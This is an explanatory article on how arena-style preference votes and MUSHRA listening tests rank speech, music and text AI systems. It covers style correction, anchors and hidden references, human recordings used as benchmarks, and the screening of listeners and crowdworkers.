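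Most companies offer several voices, and a voter may choose a clip because they like the speaker. Artificial Analysis therefore runs two speech boards. On the controlled board, every system clones the same eight English-language voices from professional recordings, two women and two men each from the US and the UK, and both clips in a comparison use the same voice. Systems that accept only a short recording get a shorter cut, so the conditions aren't quite identical. The other board uses up to eight of each company's own voices and matches them by gender and accent, so a mediocre system with an appealing voice should do better there. People who plan to use a company's stock voices need that ranking, while the controlled one is more useful to developers comparing the underlying models.

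*HeyGen Voice* (2026), HeyGen Research's paper on the company's own cloning system, points out that voters on the controlled board never hear the reference recording, so a system isn't penalized for changing the voice. HeyGen entered a setting that reshapes the speaker's delivery to suit a pictured scene, such as a recording studio, and that setting led the board on 9 October 2026 with 1,201 points. In HeyGen's own listening test, which used rougher recordings, the same setting beat a more faithful one on clarity in 77% of decisive votes but won only 28% on similarity to the original speaker. The board's professional recordings leave less to clean up, but the setting may still have won some votes there by improving a voice it was meant only to copy.

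The same person's voice can also win or lose votes depending on its mood. When Huo and colleagues had listeners compare recordings of speakers reading the same sentence in different ways, sad readings got only 22% of the vote against neutral ones. A mournful reading should probably lose if the text is a weather forecast, but voters need to know if it comes from a funeral speech. An isolated line often doesn't give the systems enough context to choose the right mood either, so the owner could provide a short description of the situation to voters and to every system that accepts instructions.

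Differences in speed are easy to hide from listeners. Music Arena waits until both tracks are ready, but it also records how long each system took. Kim and colleagues planned to show speed in a separate leaderboard column, as seconds of music per second of waiting, so a system that makes 30 seconds of music in 3 seconds would get a 10. Readers who need a fast system could check that column. Artificial Analysis has no delays to hide because it prepares the clips in advance.

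Scale AI streams both answers as the models write them, so users can see which is slower. Users preferred the slower one. Scale AI suspects that they take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference could explain the preference. For example, the slower models may have written better answers.

Scale AI's report also gives an example of how formatting can affect a ranking. Models that often returned text without Markdown, the markup for headings, lists and bold type, tended to rank lower. These included OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Scale AI showed the answers as the models had formatted them and corrected the scores afterwards. It could instead have asked every model to use Markdown, or shown all answers as plain text.

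### Adjusting the scores for style

Operators call this kind of correction style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features of an answer to the Bradley–Terry model: its length in tokens and its numbers of headers, list items and bold passages. The chance that A beats B then becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

s = ln 10 × (RA − RB)/400 + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4

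Each z measures how much the two answers differ in one feature, and its γ is the weight that voters appear to give to that difference. When the answers have the same style, every z is zero and the formula is the same as the one for plain votes. The program can estimate the scores and weights together because each model's answers vary in style from one vote to the next.

To get z, the program first divides the difference between the two answers' lengths by the sum of their lengths. Li and colleagues explain this with two pairs of answers that both differ by 20 tokens. The formula gives about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, which are practically the same length, and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, which are very different lengths. The program then rescales the results so that one unit is one standard deviation, a fairly typical difference.

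*RSI Arena* provides weights from two rounds of voting in October 2026. AI agents trained most of its models without human help. The brackets show 95% intervals, and the last column shows the values Arena published in 2024.

| Feature | *RSI Arena*, first round | *RSI Arena*, second round | Arena, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 0.17 (−0.04 to 0.37) | 0.39 (0.24 to 0.56) | 0.25 |
| List items | 0.29 (0.12 to 0.49) | 0.22 (0.07 to 0.37) | 0.03 |
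| Headers | −0.01 (−0.19 to 0.17) | 0.12 (−0.02 to 0.25) | 0.02 |
| Bold passages | 0.22 (0.03 to 0.45) | −0.01 (−0.16 to 0.16) | 0.02 |

A length weight of 0.39 means that, between two equally strong models, the one whose answer is longer by one standard deviation should win about 60% of the time. That advantage is worth 68 points, compared with 43 points under Arena's weight of 0.25. The intervals are wide because *RSI Arena* had only 795 usable votes for the first fit and 1,096 for the second, and with so few votes the right size of the correction is uncertain. A small arena shouldn't use another arena's weights either, because the effects of style vary. Li and colleagues found that length mattered far more than formatting, but lists seem to have mattered a good deal to *RSI Arena*'s voters, some of whom were at a conference on language models. In August 2025, Arena found that style worked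 differently in its search comparisons, and went back to the plain model for them while it investigated.

The correction can change a ranking considerably. When Li and colleagues introduced it, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, a model trained by NVIDIA's staff led the best agent-trained model by 21 points before the correction and was level with it afterwards.

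Whether the corrected ranking is better depends on why voters liked the longer answers. Suppose a model explains every step when a question is difficult, and people vote for it because they can follow the reasoning. Its winning answers are also its long ones, so the program attributes some of the wins to length and lowers the model's score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that step-by-step explanations, for example, may make an answer both longer and better. Arena later introduced a similar correction for the sentiment of answers, and likewise warned that positive answers may also be better ones.

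Scale AI's correction for loading time has the same weakness. The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 ranked second without corrections and seventh after a correction for loading time alone. Thinking takes time and, as Scale AI found, helps with difficult prompts, so the correction may have removed some of the benefit of thinking. If Scale AI had held back the faster answer until both were ready, as Music Arena does, the wait could not have influenced anyone's vote, and slower models would have kept the votes their answers earned.

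A length correction can also remove too little of the effect of length. Between the two rounds of *RSI Arena*, the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash retrained its model using voters' feedback. The model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its corrected score rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 below. If the correction removed the whole effect of length, this was a large improvement in substance, which is plausible because 61 tokens is only a few sentences. But the correction's four simple terms may not capture how voters react to an eightfold increase in length, and we can't tell from the votes alone which explanation is right.

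An experiment could measure how length and formatting affect votes. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials that varied both deliberately, much as Huo and colleagues varied loudness. Until an arena runs such trials, its operator should control what they can before the vote and publish the scores with and without the style correction. In the invented speech arena, correcting for leftover differences in volume would be safe, but correcting for clip length could penalise a system for pausing in the right places.

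### Order and listening time

The order of the samples can also influence judgments. The ITU points out that if all assessors heard the items in the same order, nobody could tell whether the scores came from the sounds or from the sequence. MUSHRA tests therefore randomise the order, and the speech arenas shuffle which system comes first. When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons in 2026, it found that people favoured the answer on the left, and it added a term to its model to correct for this.

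Random placement prevents such a bias from helping any one system, but the bias still makes the differences between systems look smaller. If 10% of voters always choose the left-hand clip, a system A that would otherwise beat B 64% of the time wins 62.6% of the time, and a gap of 100 points shrinks to about 90.

Arenas also have to make sure that people listen before they vote, but the minimum listening times in the Speech Arena and Music Arena only keep out people who vote without listening at all. At 150 words a minute, the rate that Artificial Analysis uses in its price estimates, the Speech Arena's three-second minimum covers seven or eight words. A voter who stops there will miss a mispronounced name at the end of a longer sentence. Music Arena's four-second minimum may end before the singing starts.

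If the clips are short, the owner of the invented arena could require voters to play each one to the end. Some visitors would leave, but the remaining votes would be based on the whole sentence. This doesn't work for music, because few people will listen to two complete songs for one vote. Music Arena records when voters play and pause each track, so its operators can at least check whether those who listened longer voted differently.

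MUSHRA excerpts should not exceed twelve seconds. Short excerpts tire listeners less and are more uniform. The ITU explains that people may score a long excerpt based on its beginning, its end or whichever part they happened to loop. Twelve seconds of speech is about 30 words, whereas a line at TTS Arena's 1,000-character limit would take more than a minute to read aloud.

However, the limit would hide some faults of synthetic speech. *HeyGen Voice* describes how the voice and room sound can drift over a long script when a system produces it in pieces, and listeners won't notice this in a single sentence. The ITU permits longer excerpts when the question requires them, as it would in a test of audiobook voices, if the experimenter gives the reason in the report.

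### Pairs or several samples at once

An arena shows two samples at a time, but a MUSHRA trial can present up to 12 signals on one screen. If a trial includes all six invented systems, one assessor's scores for a single sentence give a result for each of the 15 pairs. An arena would need 15 votes to cover those pairs, probably from 15 people using different headphones and hearing different sentences. The scores also show how large the assessor thinks each difference is, which a vote for A or B doesn't.

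These 15 results provide less information than 15 separate votes because they all depend on one person's hearing and taste. If the assessor misjudges system C, the error affects all five of its comparisons. Assessors also grade each signal partly by comparing it with the others in the trial, so an unusually bad system might raise the scores of the rest.

Pairs are much easier for untrained visitors, who only have to remember two samples and choose one. For long outputs, pairs are the only practical choice, because hardly anyone would read 12 essays before voting. Short speech clips can be compared in slightly larger groups. HeyGen asked users who were cloning their own voice to pick the best of three unlabelled versions, and counted a choice only if they had played all three. Among users who chose either HeyGen or its competitor Cartesia, 54.1% chose HeyGen, the same share as when other users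 compared only those two. Each choice also showed that the winner beat two systems instead of one. For the six invented systems, playing three clips of one sentence would take perhaps 30 seconds, which many visitors might accept.

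## Adding hidden references and anchors

In the MUSHRA test of the six invented speech systems, each screen would present nine unlabelled signals, one from each system plus a hidden reference and two anchors. The laboratory would add the reference and anchors only to make the systems' scores easier to interpret and trust. Most arenas have nothing comparable, so their operators can report that A beats B, but not whether either sounds good.

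### What the controls are for

A hidden reference shows whether a listener notices flaws. The ITU compares scores for clean controls with scores for damaged signals to establish that listeners are grading the damage at all. This check matters most when flaws are small. MUSHRA is meant for larger flaws, which everyone hears, and the hard part is weighing one kind of fault against another. The ITU therefore considers a hidden reference unnecessary for this check in MUSHRA, though it still marks the top of the scale.

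Anchors help at the lower end of the scale. One person who hears only six decent voices may score them all between 70 and 85, while another spreads the same voices from 10 to 95. If both also hear a plainly bad clip and a mediocre one, they are more likely to agree on what "poor" and "fair" mean. Anchors also help identify inattentive listeners. Someone who gives a badly muffled clip 95 probably wasn't listening, and laboratories may exclude people for this. The ITU made the middle anchor mandatory only when it revised the standard. *Revision of Rec. ITU-R BS.1534* (Liebetrau, Nagel and colleagues, 2015) describes this and several other changes as reducing bias and systematic error.

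Only some of this carries over to an arena. Voters choose between two clips instead of rating them, so they have no scale to use inconsistently, and an anchor in one vote doesn't make the next more reliable. But controls can still catch careless voters and help readers interpret the scores. Suppose system D has 1,000 points in the invented arena. It could have that score whether it sounds like a professional narrator or an old station announcement. If D also wins 45% of its votes against a human reading and 97% against a crude old synthesizer, readers know roughly how good it is.

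### Choosing an anchor

The filter for the standard low anchor has to be steep, cutting the sound by at least 25 decibels at 4 kHz and 50 decibels at 4.5 kHz. The two standard cut-offs, 3.5 kHz and 7 kHz, match the lines that broadcasters use for coordinating staff and for commentary. An engineer therefore knows what the anchors sound like and can imagine how a codec that scores close to one of them would sound.

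Muffling is a less obvious choice for systems that fail in other ways. The ITU wants anchors to have faults like those of the systems under test, and Attachment 5 to the MUSHRA standard describes how a better anchor should behave. Compared with the standard anchors, it should lead listeners to use more of the scale for the systems and should sound more like those systems, even if people then take longer to judge it. It should not substantially change the systems' order, it should allow sensitive comparison of mid-range systems, and its effect should depend little on the excerpt. The low and middle anchors should score about 20 to 30 points apart.

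The requirement about order is awkward because it makes the ranking obtained with the old anchors the standard for the new ones, so an anchor that corrected a mistake in that ranking would seem to fail. The requirement about excerpts is more useful for speech. For instance, an anchor that mispronounces only numbers would be a low anchor on lines that contain numbers and a good voice on the rest.

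### When there is no single correct output

A human reading is only one of several good ways to say a sentence. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues, 2024) tested how much using a human recording as the reference distorts the scores. The study collected 246,000 ratings from 492 native speakers of Hindi and Tamil. Each person rated five unlabelled clips for each of 100 sentences: one from each of three text-to-speech systems (FastSpeech 2, StyleTTS 2 and VITS), a human recording and an anchor.

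In the standard version, 113 Hindi and 100 Tamil raters had the human recording both as a labelled reference and among the unlabelled clips. Another 102 Hindi and 97 Tamil raters took a version called MUSHRA-NMR ("no mentioned reference"), in which the recording appeared only among the unlabelled clips.

| Average score | Hindi, reference labelled | Hindi, no label | Tamil, reference labelled | Tamil, no label |
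|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording | 84.2 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 78.7 |
| StyleTTS 2 | 66.7 | 68.1 | 71.4 | 76.6 |
| VITS | 67.7 | 68.8 | 65.7 | 68.5 |
| FastSpeech 2 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 66.8 |
| Anchor | 70.8 | 71.8 | 20.1 | 21.9 |
| Human recording's lead over the best system | 16.5 | 7.6 | 13.8 | 2.1 |

When the human recording was not labelled, its lead shrank by more than half in Hindi and nearly disappeared in Tamil. Varadhan and colleagues attribute this to reference-matching bias. A rater may mark a system down for stressing a different word than the labelled narrator did, even though both readings are natural. In a follow-up survey of 89 raters, 55% preferred one of two samples because it was closer to the reference.

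A separate test supports the idea that the labelled version exaggerated the gap. Fifteen listeners per language compared each system directly with the human recording, without knowing which was which, on a scale from −3 to +3. In Hindi, VITS and StyleTTS 2 scored only about 0.1 below the human recording. In Tamil, StyleTTS 2 scored 0.24 above it, and listeners preferred StyleTTS 2 in 54% of comparisons and the human recording in 41%.

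However, it's less clear that the label made raters penalise good synthetic speech. Most of the change in the table comes from the human recording, which scored 7.8 points lower in Hindi and 6.5 lower in Tamil without the label. The best Hindi system gained only 1.1 points, and the best Tamil system 5.3. Perhaps raters in the standard version recognised the hidden copy of the labelled clip and scored it highly because they knew it was the reference. That would exaggerate the gap between the recording and the systems just as much, even if no one penalised the systems.

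The two versions also had different raters, and people used the scale very differently. The published margins of about ±0.4 points were calculated as if all the ratings were independent, even though each rater gave 100 ratings per system. In an extension of the original Hindi test, Varadhan and colleagues added a fourth system and a second copy of VITS. The human recording scored 76.4 and VITS 69.0, a gap of 7.4 points, which is similar to the gap in the unlabelled version. They don't mention dropping the label in this extension. If they kept it, the choice of raters or the other clips on the screen may matter about as much as the label.

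The best evidence for a penalty comes from another variant, in which raters filled in a score sheet. They counted mispronunciations, odd pauses, skipped words and other faults, and rated liveliness, voice quality and rhythm. The final score was the average of those three ratings minus points for faults, from 5 for a mild mispronunciation to 25 for a skipped word. With this sheet, removing the label narrowed the Hindi gap from 15.3 points to 3.0, mostly because VITS gained 10 points. The Tamil gap only fell from 5.8 to 4.9. Each of these versions had only 20 raters per language. The gap was also smaller in an English test with 30 raters, about 1 point instead of 9, but that test removed the label and introduced the score sheet at the same time.

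In the two large tests, the systems ranked in the same order whether or not the human recording was labelled. An arena owner could therefore probably use either version just to rank A to F, but should leave the human recording unlabelled to report how close the systems are to human speech.

Varadhan and colleagues also used a different anchor in each language. The Hindi anchor was the human recording, degraded by resampling at 3.5 kHz, and it scored higher than all three systems. They attributed this to reference matching too, but the anchor scored just as high when listeners had no labelled reference. A simpler explanation is that listeners prefer muffled human speech to clear synthetic speech with worse rhythm and intonation. For Tamil, they instead degraded the output of StyleTTS 2 by flattening its pitch, slowing it down, introducing mispronunciations, and making it skip or repeat words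 in a fifth of the samples. This anchor scored about 20.

They conclude that a good anchor unfairly lowers the other scores and a bad one has no effect, so it may be best to use none. The experiment can't show this, because nobody rated the same systems in the same language with both anchors, or with and without one. It does support the ITU's advice that an anchor should resemble the systems being tested, since an anchor with the faults of synthetic speech worked as a low anchor and one with the standard kind of degradation didn't.

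### Scores that crowd at the top

The ITU says MUSHRA scores should ideally fall between 20 and 80. If most are above 80, it may mean that the assessors were naive, the material was too easy or MUSHRA was the wrong test. For good speech systems, the choice of test would be a problem even with excellent assessors and difficult sentences, because MUSHRA's scale leaves little room between a nearly human voice and the reference, and none above the reference. A system that reads a line better than the narrator can at most tie with the narrator's recording.

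The score sheet made the crowding worse. In its unlabelled Tamil version, the three systems scored 83, 84 and 91, and the human recording scored 96. Varadhan and colleagues welcomed the high scores because they agreed with the direct comparisons, while the ITU would treat them as a warning. I think both views can be right, because the systems may all deserve high scores, and a scale on which everything scores above 80 may still separate them poorly.

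Pairwise votes avoid this limit, because a voter can always pick the better of two excellent clips. Design Arena says it uses them because the five-point mean opinion score saturates. The ITU's own alternative is BS.2132, which has no given reference. No sample defines 100, so a system can score above a human reading. The ITU still advises experimenters to include one or more systems of well-understood quality where possible, to put the other results in context. Adding a human reading and an old synthesizer to systems A to F would give a trial eight signals, which is within the recommended range. The owner shouldn't call the result a MUSHRA test, though, because the ITU complains that people often misuse the name for tests without a reference and anchors.

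### Human recordings in speech rankings

Two speech rankings already include human speech. For Design Arena's realism benchmark, a native speaker records each of the 500 prompts, and the recordings enter the pool as another competitor. The operator can then calculate how often each model beats a person. The two voices in each pair are of the same gender.

For its VOICE-H benchmark, Askable Labs (2026) took human clips from recorded user interviews. Members of its research panel compared 17 speech systems and the original speakers on 100 passages, in 15,217 pairs. Mitchell (2026) reported in *AI voices beat humans on emotion in Askable benchmark* that the human recordings came second of ten after the first round, with 1,045 points against the leader's 1,101. By October, the human recordings were ninth of 18, and at least five of the eight systems above them had joined since July.

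This doesn't show that eight machines speak better than people. The human clips drew 180 of the 458 complaints about recording quality, for faults such as muffled sound, crackle and crying babies, and lost the vote in 138 of those 180 cases. Many speakers also described emotional events in a matter-of-fact tone, as people do in interviews. When raters criticised a speaker's emotional delivery, the human clip lost 69 of 87 comparisons. The current recordings are still a useful comparison point, but they can't mark the top of the scale. Askable Labs plans to use better recordings from more natural conversations.

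Better recordings won't necessarily score highest either. Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *The State Of TTS*, used professional voice actors, whose recordings averaged 74.8 in a MUSHRA test. Three speech systems scored higher, including PlayHT, which came first at 85.4, and XTTS, at 76.6. In another test, listeners heard one clip at a time and said whether it was a person or a machine. They took XTTS for a person 42% of the time, compared with 71% for the actors. A voice can apparently please listeners more than an actor's and still sound synthetic. A human recording is therefore a better upper marker for "Which sounds more human?" than for "Which do you prefer?"

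The marker is imperfect even for judging humanness. Listeners in the same study accepted real recordings from three common speech collections as human only 71% to 78% of the time. People may also be growing more suspicious. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* found that its 1,768 participants identified real speech correctly 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7% in a 2021 baseline, while accuracy on fakes barely changed. For some purposes, a human voice isn't the best standard. AIP Publishing's *AI Voices Are Easier to Understand than Human Voices* (2026) describes research in which voice clones were more intelligible than human speech in noisy surroundings.

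For the invented arena, the owner could have professional narrators read the 100 fixed lines in a studio, with the same description of the situation that the systems receive. At twelve seconds a line, each narrator would supply 20 minutes of finished audio. Two narrators per line would be better than one, because the owner could also pair their readings and see how votes split between two good ones. A small panel should first check that the readings sound convincing, since a dull reading would be easy for the systems to beat.

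Comparisons with human readings would use up votes. If one in ten of the arena's 1,500 votes included a human reading, each system would be compared with one only 25 times, and a 50% win rate would have a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Narrowing the interval to 45% to 55% would take about 384 votes per system, or 2,300 in all.

An arena can't prepare a human reading of a line a visitor has just typed. TTS Arena could record the lines in its own pool, but it counts each line only once, so each recording would serve only one rated vote. Reusing a fixed set of lines makes narration much cheaper per vote.

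The owner could use an old speech system as the low anchor, because its faults are real. If the lines are fixed, 100 saved clips are enough, and the system doesn't need to be kept running. The owner could run a small BS.2132 session to check that the anchor sounds poor on nearly every line, and to help choose a middle anchor 20 to 30 points above it. Artificial Analysis already does something close to this by keeping older versions of models on its boards while they remain eligible, though it doesn't present them as anchors.

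### Music and text

A human-made track is harder to supply than a human reading because Music Arena's visitors write their own prompts, and no musician can record a matching track while the visitor waits. The operator could instead license 100 little-known tracks, write a prompt describing each one, and have every system generate music from that prompt. Voters would then compare the results with the original track under the same time limit.

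In a codec test, the original recording is the correct answer, but a human-made track would be only one good answer to a music prompt. A prompt such as "slow folk song with fiddle and a female singer" leaves out most of what makes a particular song good, and a voter may prefer another melody. Well-known tracks would be unsuitable because voters might recognise them and a system might have learned them during training. Including human-made tracks would still show how often people choose generated music over competent human work. An early music generator would make a suitable low anchor if it can handle the same prompts, including those that ask for vocals.

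For text, an expert's answer is the natural candidate for the hidden reference. Experts would have to answer a fixed set of prompts, and if each answer took half an hour, 200 prompts would take 100 hours. Voters might also recognise the expert by style. A doctor may answer in three plain sentences where a chatbot writes a page with headings, and votes would then partly measure voters' taste for length and formatting. The operator could ask experts to write answers about as long as the chatbots', or let them edit a draft for style without changing its substance.

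An expert's answer might also lose to a fluent wrong one, because ordinary voters can't always tell which is correct. Other experts can check correctness, so the expert's answer can still mark the top of that scale, and its share of the open vote shows how closely popularity follows correctness. For poems or advice on a difficult friendship, where experts themselves disagree, the expert's answer would be only another competitor.

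An old model is the most practical low anchor for text, and the only control here that works with visitors' own prompts. The operator needs a model whose weights are available, so that no company can change or withdraw it. The operator should exclude prompts about events more recent than the old model's training data, because it would lose those comparisons however well it wrote. For fixed prompts, the operator could instead take a good answer and plant an error of the kind models make, then tell voters about the error after they vote. This comes closer to the ITU's idea that an anchor should resemble the systems' own faults, but it works only if voters know enough to notice the error.

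All of these are proposals. The human recordings at Design Arena and Askable Labs are the nearest existing examples, and both are for speech.

### Anchors people hear and scores fixed at 1,000

Arena operators also use the word "anchor" for a model whose score they fix at a chosen number. They can choose any model and any number because only the gaps between scores matter. Artificial Analysis fixes one model on each board at 1,000. If the owner of the invented arena fixes system B at 1,000 and A has 1,100, fixing A at 1,000 instead gives B 900. The gap is still 100 points, so the predicted votes between them stay the same.

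Fixing a score does not change what voters hear and gives no information about quality. In *HeyGen Voice*, for example, the company fixed one setting of its system at 1,000 on five separate scales. That setting came first of five on clarity and last on similarity to the original speaker, but its score was 1,000 on both.

The two kinds of anchor can be combined. If the owner fixed the human readings at 1,000 points, then under the model, a system with 1,050 points would be expected to win 57% of decisive votes against them. Readers could understand that without knowing the other systems. The owner should still publish the actual win rate against the human readings, because people may respond to human speech in ways that a single strength score doesn't capture.

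### Likeness to a voice

Voters can't answer some questions without a reference. For example, voters on Artificial Analysis' controlled board never hear the target voice, so they can't judge how closely a clone resembles it.

HeyGen's listening tests show that adding a reference recording can reverse a ranking. One group of listeners compared clones from ElevenLabs and Cartesia without hearing the original speaker, and chose ElevenLabs as the better narrator in 70% of decided votes. Another group also heard a ten-second excerpt of the speaker and judged which clone was more similar, choosing Cartesia in 62% of decided votes. HeyGen competes with both companies, but had no obvious reason to favour either.

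Users cloning their own voice needed no excerpt because they knew how it should sound. When they picked from three clones, 35% chose Cartesia's, 23% chose ElevenLabs', and the rest chose HeyGen's. On the controlled board, ElevenLabs' system scored higher than Cartesia's, with 1,162 points to 1,142, but each score is uncertain by about 15 points, so that order is not settled.

An arena for cloned voices should therefore ask about likeness in a separate vote and play the target voice first. A labelled reference is appropriate here because the task is to match it. The excerpt should contain different words from the clones, so that voters compare the voices and aren't tempted to reward a system for copying the stresses of one reading.

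## Screening listeners and voters

A few people in every listening test misunderstand the task, use a broken earpiece or click at random to finish sooner. Laboratories therefore screen assessors before a test and check their scores afterwards. Arenas accept almost any visitor and filter the votes later, mostly to catch bots and fraud.

### Screening a laboratory panel

The MUSHRA standard calls for assessors who have normal hearing and some experience with critical listening. The ITU uses the training session as a first test, since a person who can't hear the difference between the reference and the anchors in training probably won't hear it later.

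After the test, the experimenter excludes anyone who scored the hidden reference below 90 on more than 15% of the items, and anyone who scored the middle anchor above 90 on more than 15% of them. In the invented test of six speech systems, 15% of nine sentences is 1.35, so an assessor is excluded after a second slip under either rule. In a test with five items, the minimum, an assessor is excluded after one slip.

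However, if more than a quarter of the assessors score the middle anchor above 90 on the same item, the experimenter shouldn't exclude anyone because of that item. In that case, the filter probably did little damage, perhaps because the original recording had hardly any sound above 7 kHz.

Removing listeners who score the unlabelled reference below 90 suits codec tests but would do harm in a test of synthetic speech. In the tests by Varadhan and colleagues, the unlabelled human recordings averaged below 80, so this rule would probably have removed many people who listened carefully and preferred another reading. The invented arena's owner should apply such a rule only to faults that nobody could honestly prefer, such as a clip that skips half the sentence.

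The ITU is more cautious about discarding single scores that look odd. It flags a score that lies more than one and a half times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) above or below that middle half. The experimenter then checks the equipment and asks the assessor whether they meant to give that score. If the score was a mistake, the experimenter may delete it but must report the deletion. Otherwise it stays, because assessors differ in which faults they notice. The ITU recommends a larger panel to deal with one unusual assessor.

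### Rating the same sample twice

An assessor can score the reference and anchors correctly and still rate the systems at random. Repeated ratings reveal this, and the ITU asks for them in a pilot experiment or, preferably, in both the pilot and the main test. ITU's *Methods for Assessor Screening* (2014) describes eGauge ("expertise gauge"), a way to analyse these ratings. It calculates how well each assessor tells samples apart (discrimination) and how closely they repeat their own scores (reliability).

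Suppose an assessor in the invented test rates systems A, B and C twice on one sentence, giving 80, 60 and 40 the first time and 78, 62 and 42 the second. Discrimination is the F ratio, which divides the variation between the assessor's average scores for different samples by the variation between their scores for the same sample. This assessor's ratio is about 361. Another assessor, who gives 80, 40 and 60 and then 45, 75 and 50, gets 0.07. For reliability, eGauge divides the typical spread of scores on the panel by the assessor's own variation between repeats. An assessor who gives everything 60 both times repeats their scores perfectly but shows no discrimination, so the experimenter needs both measures.

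To find out what a person could achieve by chance, the program shuffles the systems in each assessor's data 150 times and recalculates the two measures. The ITU calls the resulting threshold the noise floor. Assessors who fall below it on either measure need more training, and the experimenter leaves out their scores.

eGauge also calculates how closely each assessor agrees with the panel, but this doesn't decide who stays. An assessor who hears differences and repeats their scores remains in the analysis even if everyone else ranks the systems in another order.

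An arena could do something similar with regular voters by showing them an earlier pair again with the sides swapped. Voters who guess will pick the same system only half the time, but so will voters who find the two clips equally good. The operator would therefore have to use pairs with a large difference in quality.

### Checking people who listen at home

Online workers in a P.808 test go through a series of checks. The current edition of the standard is ITU's *Subjective evaluation of speech quality with a crowdsourcing approach* (2021). *P.808 Multilingual Speech Enhancement Testing* (Sach, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure step by step.

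Workers first answer questions about their hearing and write down speech that they hear through noise. Another test plays hiss at increasingly high frequencies to measure how much treble reaches them. In the equipment checks that follow, workers set the volume and write down digits that alternate between the left and right ear, which is impossible with one earpiece. They also compare two clips that differ by a barely noticeable amount of noise, a difference that is hard to hear in a noisy room. Workers repeat the equipment checks and the training at fixed intervals.

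The rating session also includes clips that check whether workers are listening. Some are so good or so bad that any worker who is listening will rate them correctly. In others, a voice interrupts and asks the worker to select a particular answer. Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of trapping questions on the reliability of speech quality judgments*, compared ratings collected using several kinds of these checks with laboratory ratings. The ratings were closest to the laboratory ones when the check was a recorded voice in the middle of a clip.

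A good trap question looks like any other until the worker plays the clip. ITU's *Subjective evaluation of media quality using a crowdsourcing approach* (2018) adds that evading it should take as much effort as answering honestly. It also warns against too many traps, because they make the work long and tedious.

*An Open source Implementation of ITU-T Recommendation P.808 with Validation* (Naderi and Cutler, 2020) describes a program that implements the standard on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a website where people do small tasks for pay. Workers can be paid for ratings that the program doesn't use, such as those from someone working honestly in a noisy café. They get paid if they play every clip to the end, pass the two-ear test and answer the trap correctly. The program uses their ratings only if they also pass the quiet-room test, rate the clip of known quality correctly and don't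 give nearly the same score to everything.

The program's average ratings had a correlation of 0.954 with those from a laboratory test of 50 kinds of damage to telephone audio, with 96 votes for each kind in both tests. Naderi and Cutler also ran another test on five days, with different workers each day, and measured how well the ratings agreed across days, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Submissions that passed all the checks scored 0.719, and those that failed any check scored 0.286. Sorting submissions by the clip of known quality alone gave 0.705 for those that passed and 0.063 for those that failed.

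These figures probably exaggerate the benefit. The program approved about 89% of submissions, so the averages for the failed group come from far fewer ratings and would vary more between days even if those workers had been just as careful. Naderi and Cutler say they cannot measure the exact effect of each check because the groups are unequal.

An automatic headset check made no difference in one study, but it detected a headset in only 40% of sessions because browsers often don't list headphones without a microphone. A sound test works better. *ASR ensembling for phoneme intelligibility evaluation of speech anonymizers* (2026) required listeners to hear a Huggins pitch, a faint tone that is audible only when each ear receives a different version of the same noise. Listeners had to pass the screening again every hour.

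### MUSHRA without a laboratory

A MUSHRA trial is more demanding for untrained people than a telephone test. *Crowdsourcing MUSHRA Tests in the Age of Generative Speech Technologies* (Lechler, Moradi and Balic, 2025) describes how the networking company Cisco adapted the test for paid workers on MTurk and on Prolific, which recruits research participants.

Workers on both sites needed at least 100 completed tasks and a success rate above 97%. On Prolific, they also had to report English as their first language, no hearing difficulties and no cochlear implant. Everyone then answered questions about their listening device, tiredness, hearing and last listening test. Next, they wrote down six sets of three digits spoken in noise. Finally, they had three attempts to pass a practice trial, in which they had to rank the reference highest and the anchor lowest, and give nothing a zero.

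Lechler and colleagues also made the trials easier. The 40 speech clips lasted 6.4 seconds on average, and listeners couldn't loop part of a clip, since earlier research had found that untrained people rarely do this. Each screen held six signals: four codecs, one anchor and the hidden reference. Two of the codecs used AI, including Cisco's own.

The anchor was speech compressed with Opus, an ordinary codec, at a very low 6 kilobits per second. In a pilot, the researchers had tried the traditional anchor, a filtered copy of the recording, but participants found it harder to judge because muffled speech sounds very different from speech with coding faults.

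A listener failed a trial by rating the anchor above the hidden reference, or by giving every signal except the anchor the same score. Anyone who failed more than 20% of the trials in a block was excluded. This rule is much more lenient than the ITU's, because a listener who gives the reference 50 and the anchor 45 passes. It may also suit generative models better, because it doesn't require anyone to score the reference above 90.

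Lechler and colleagues ran the test twice on each site, several months apart, and compared each clip's average score with scores from Cisco's in-house experts.

| Comparison | Correlation of scores | Correlation of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and Prolific, both runs | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Experts and MTurk, both runs | 0.89 and 0.90 | 0.89 |
| First and second Prolific runs | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| First and second MTurk runs | 0.99 | 0.94 |

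Workers on both sites ranked the codecs in the same order as the experts. Scores became stable at about 15 responses per item on Prolific and 25 on MTurk. MTurk workers' scores also showed a ceiling effect, clustering near the top of the scale, and their averages for mid-quality codecs were further from the experts'. Repeating the test couldn't reveal this because the second group of MTurk workers scored the same way. The correlation of 0.99 between the two groups shows only that they agreed with each other.

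The expert ratings are a weak standard for comparison because each clip received only four to six votes, all from Cisco's own staff. The study also tested only four codecs, and high correlations are easier to get when systems differ clearly than when they are nearly equal. It had no group of workers who skipped the screening, so it can't show how much the checks contributed. Still, the results suggest that a developer can get a usable ranking without a laboratory. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) reused the procedure on Prolific with slightly stricter entry requirements.

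The owner of the invented arena could use it too. Lechler and colleagues advise against putting more than six signals on a screen, so each screen can hold the reference, one anchor and four systems. Three screens (A, B, C and D; A, B, E and F; C, D, E and F) would put every pair of the six systems together at least once. Collecting 15 responses to each of these screens for nine sentences would take 405 completed screens. A participant may do three blocks of about four screens, so 34 people would be enough.

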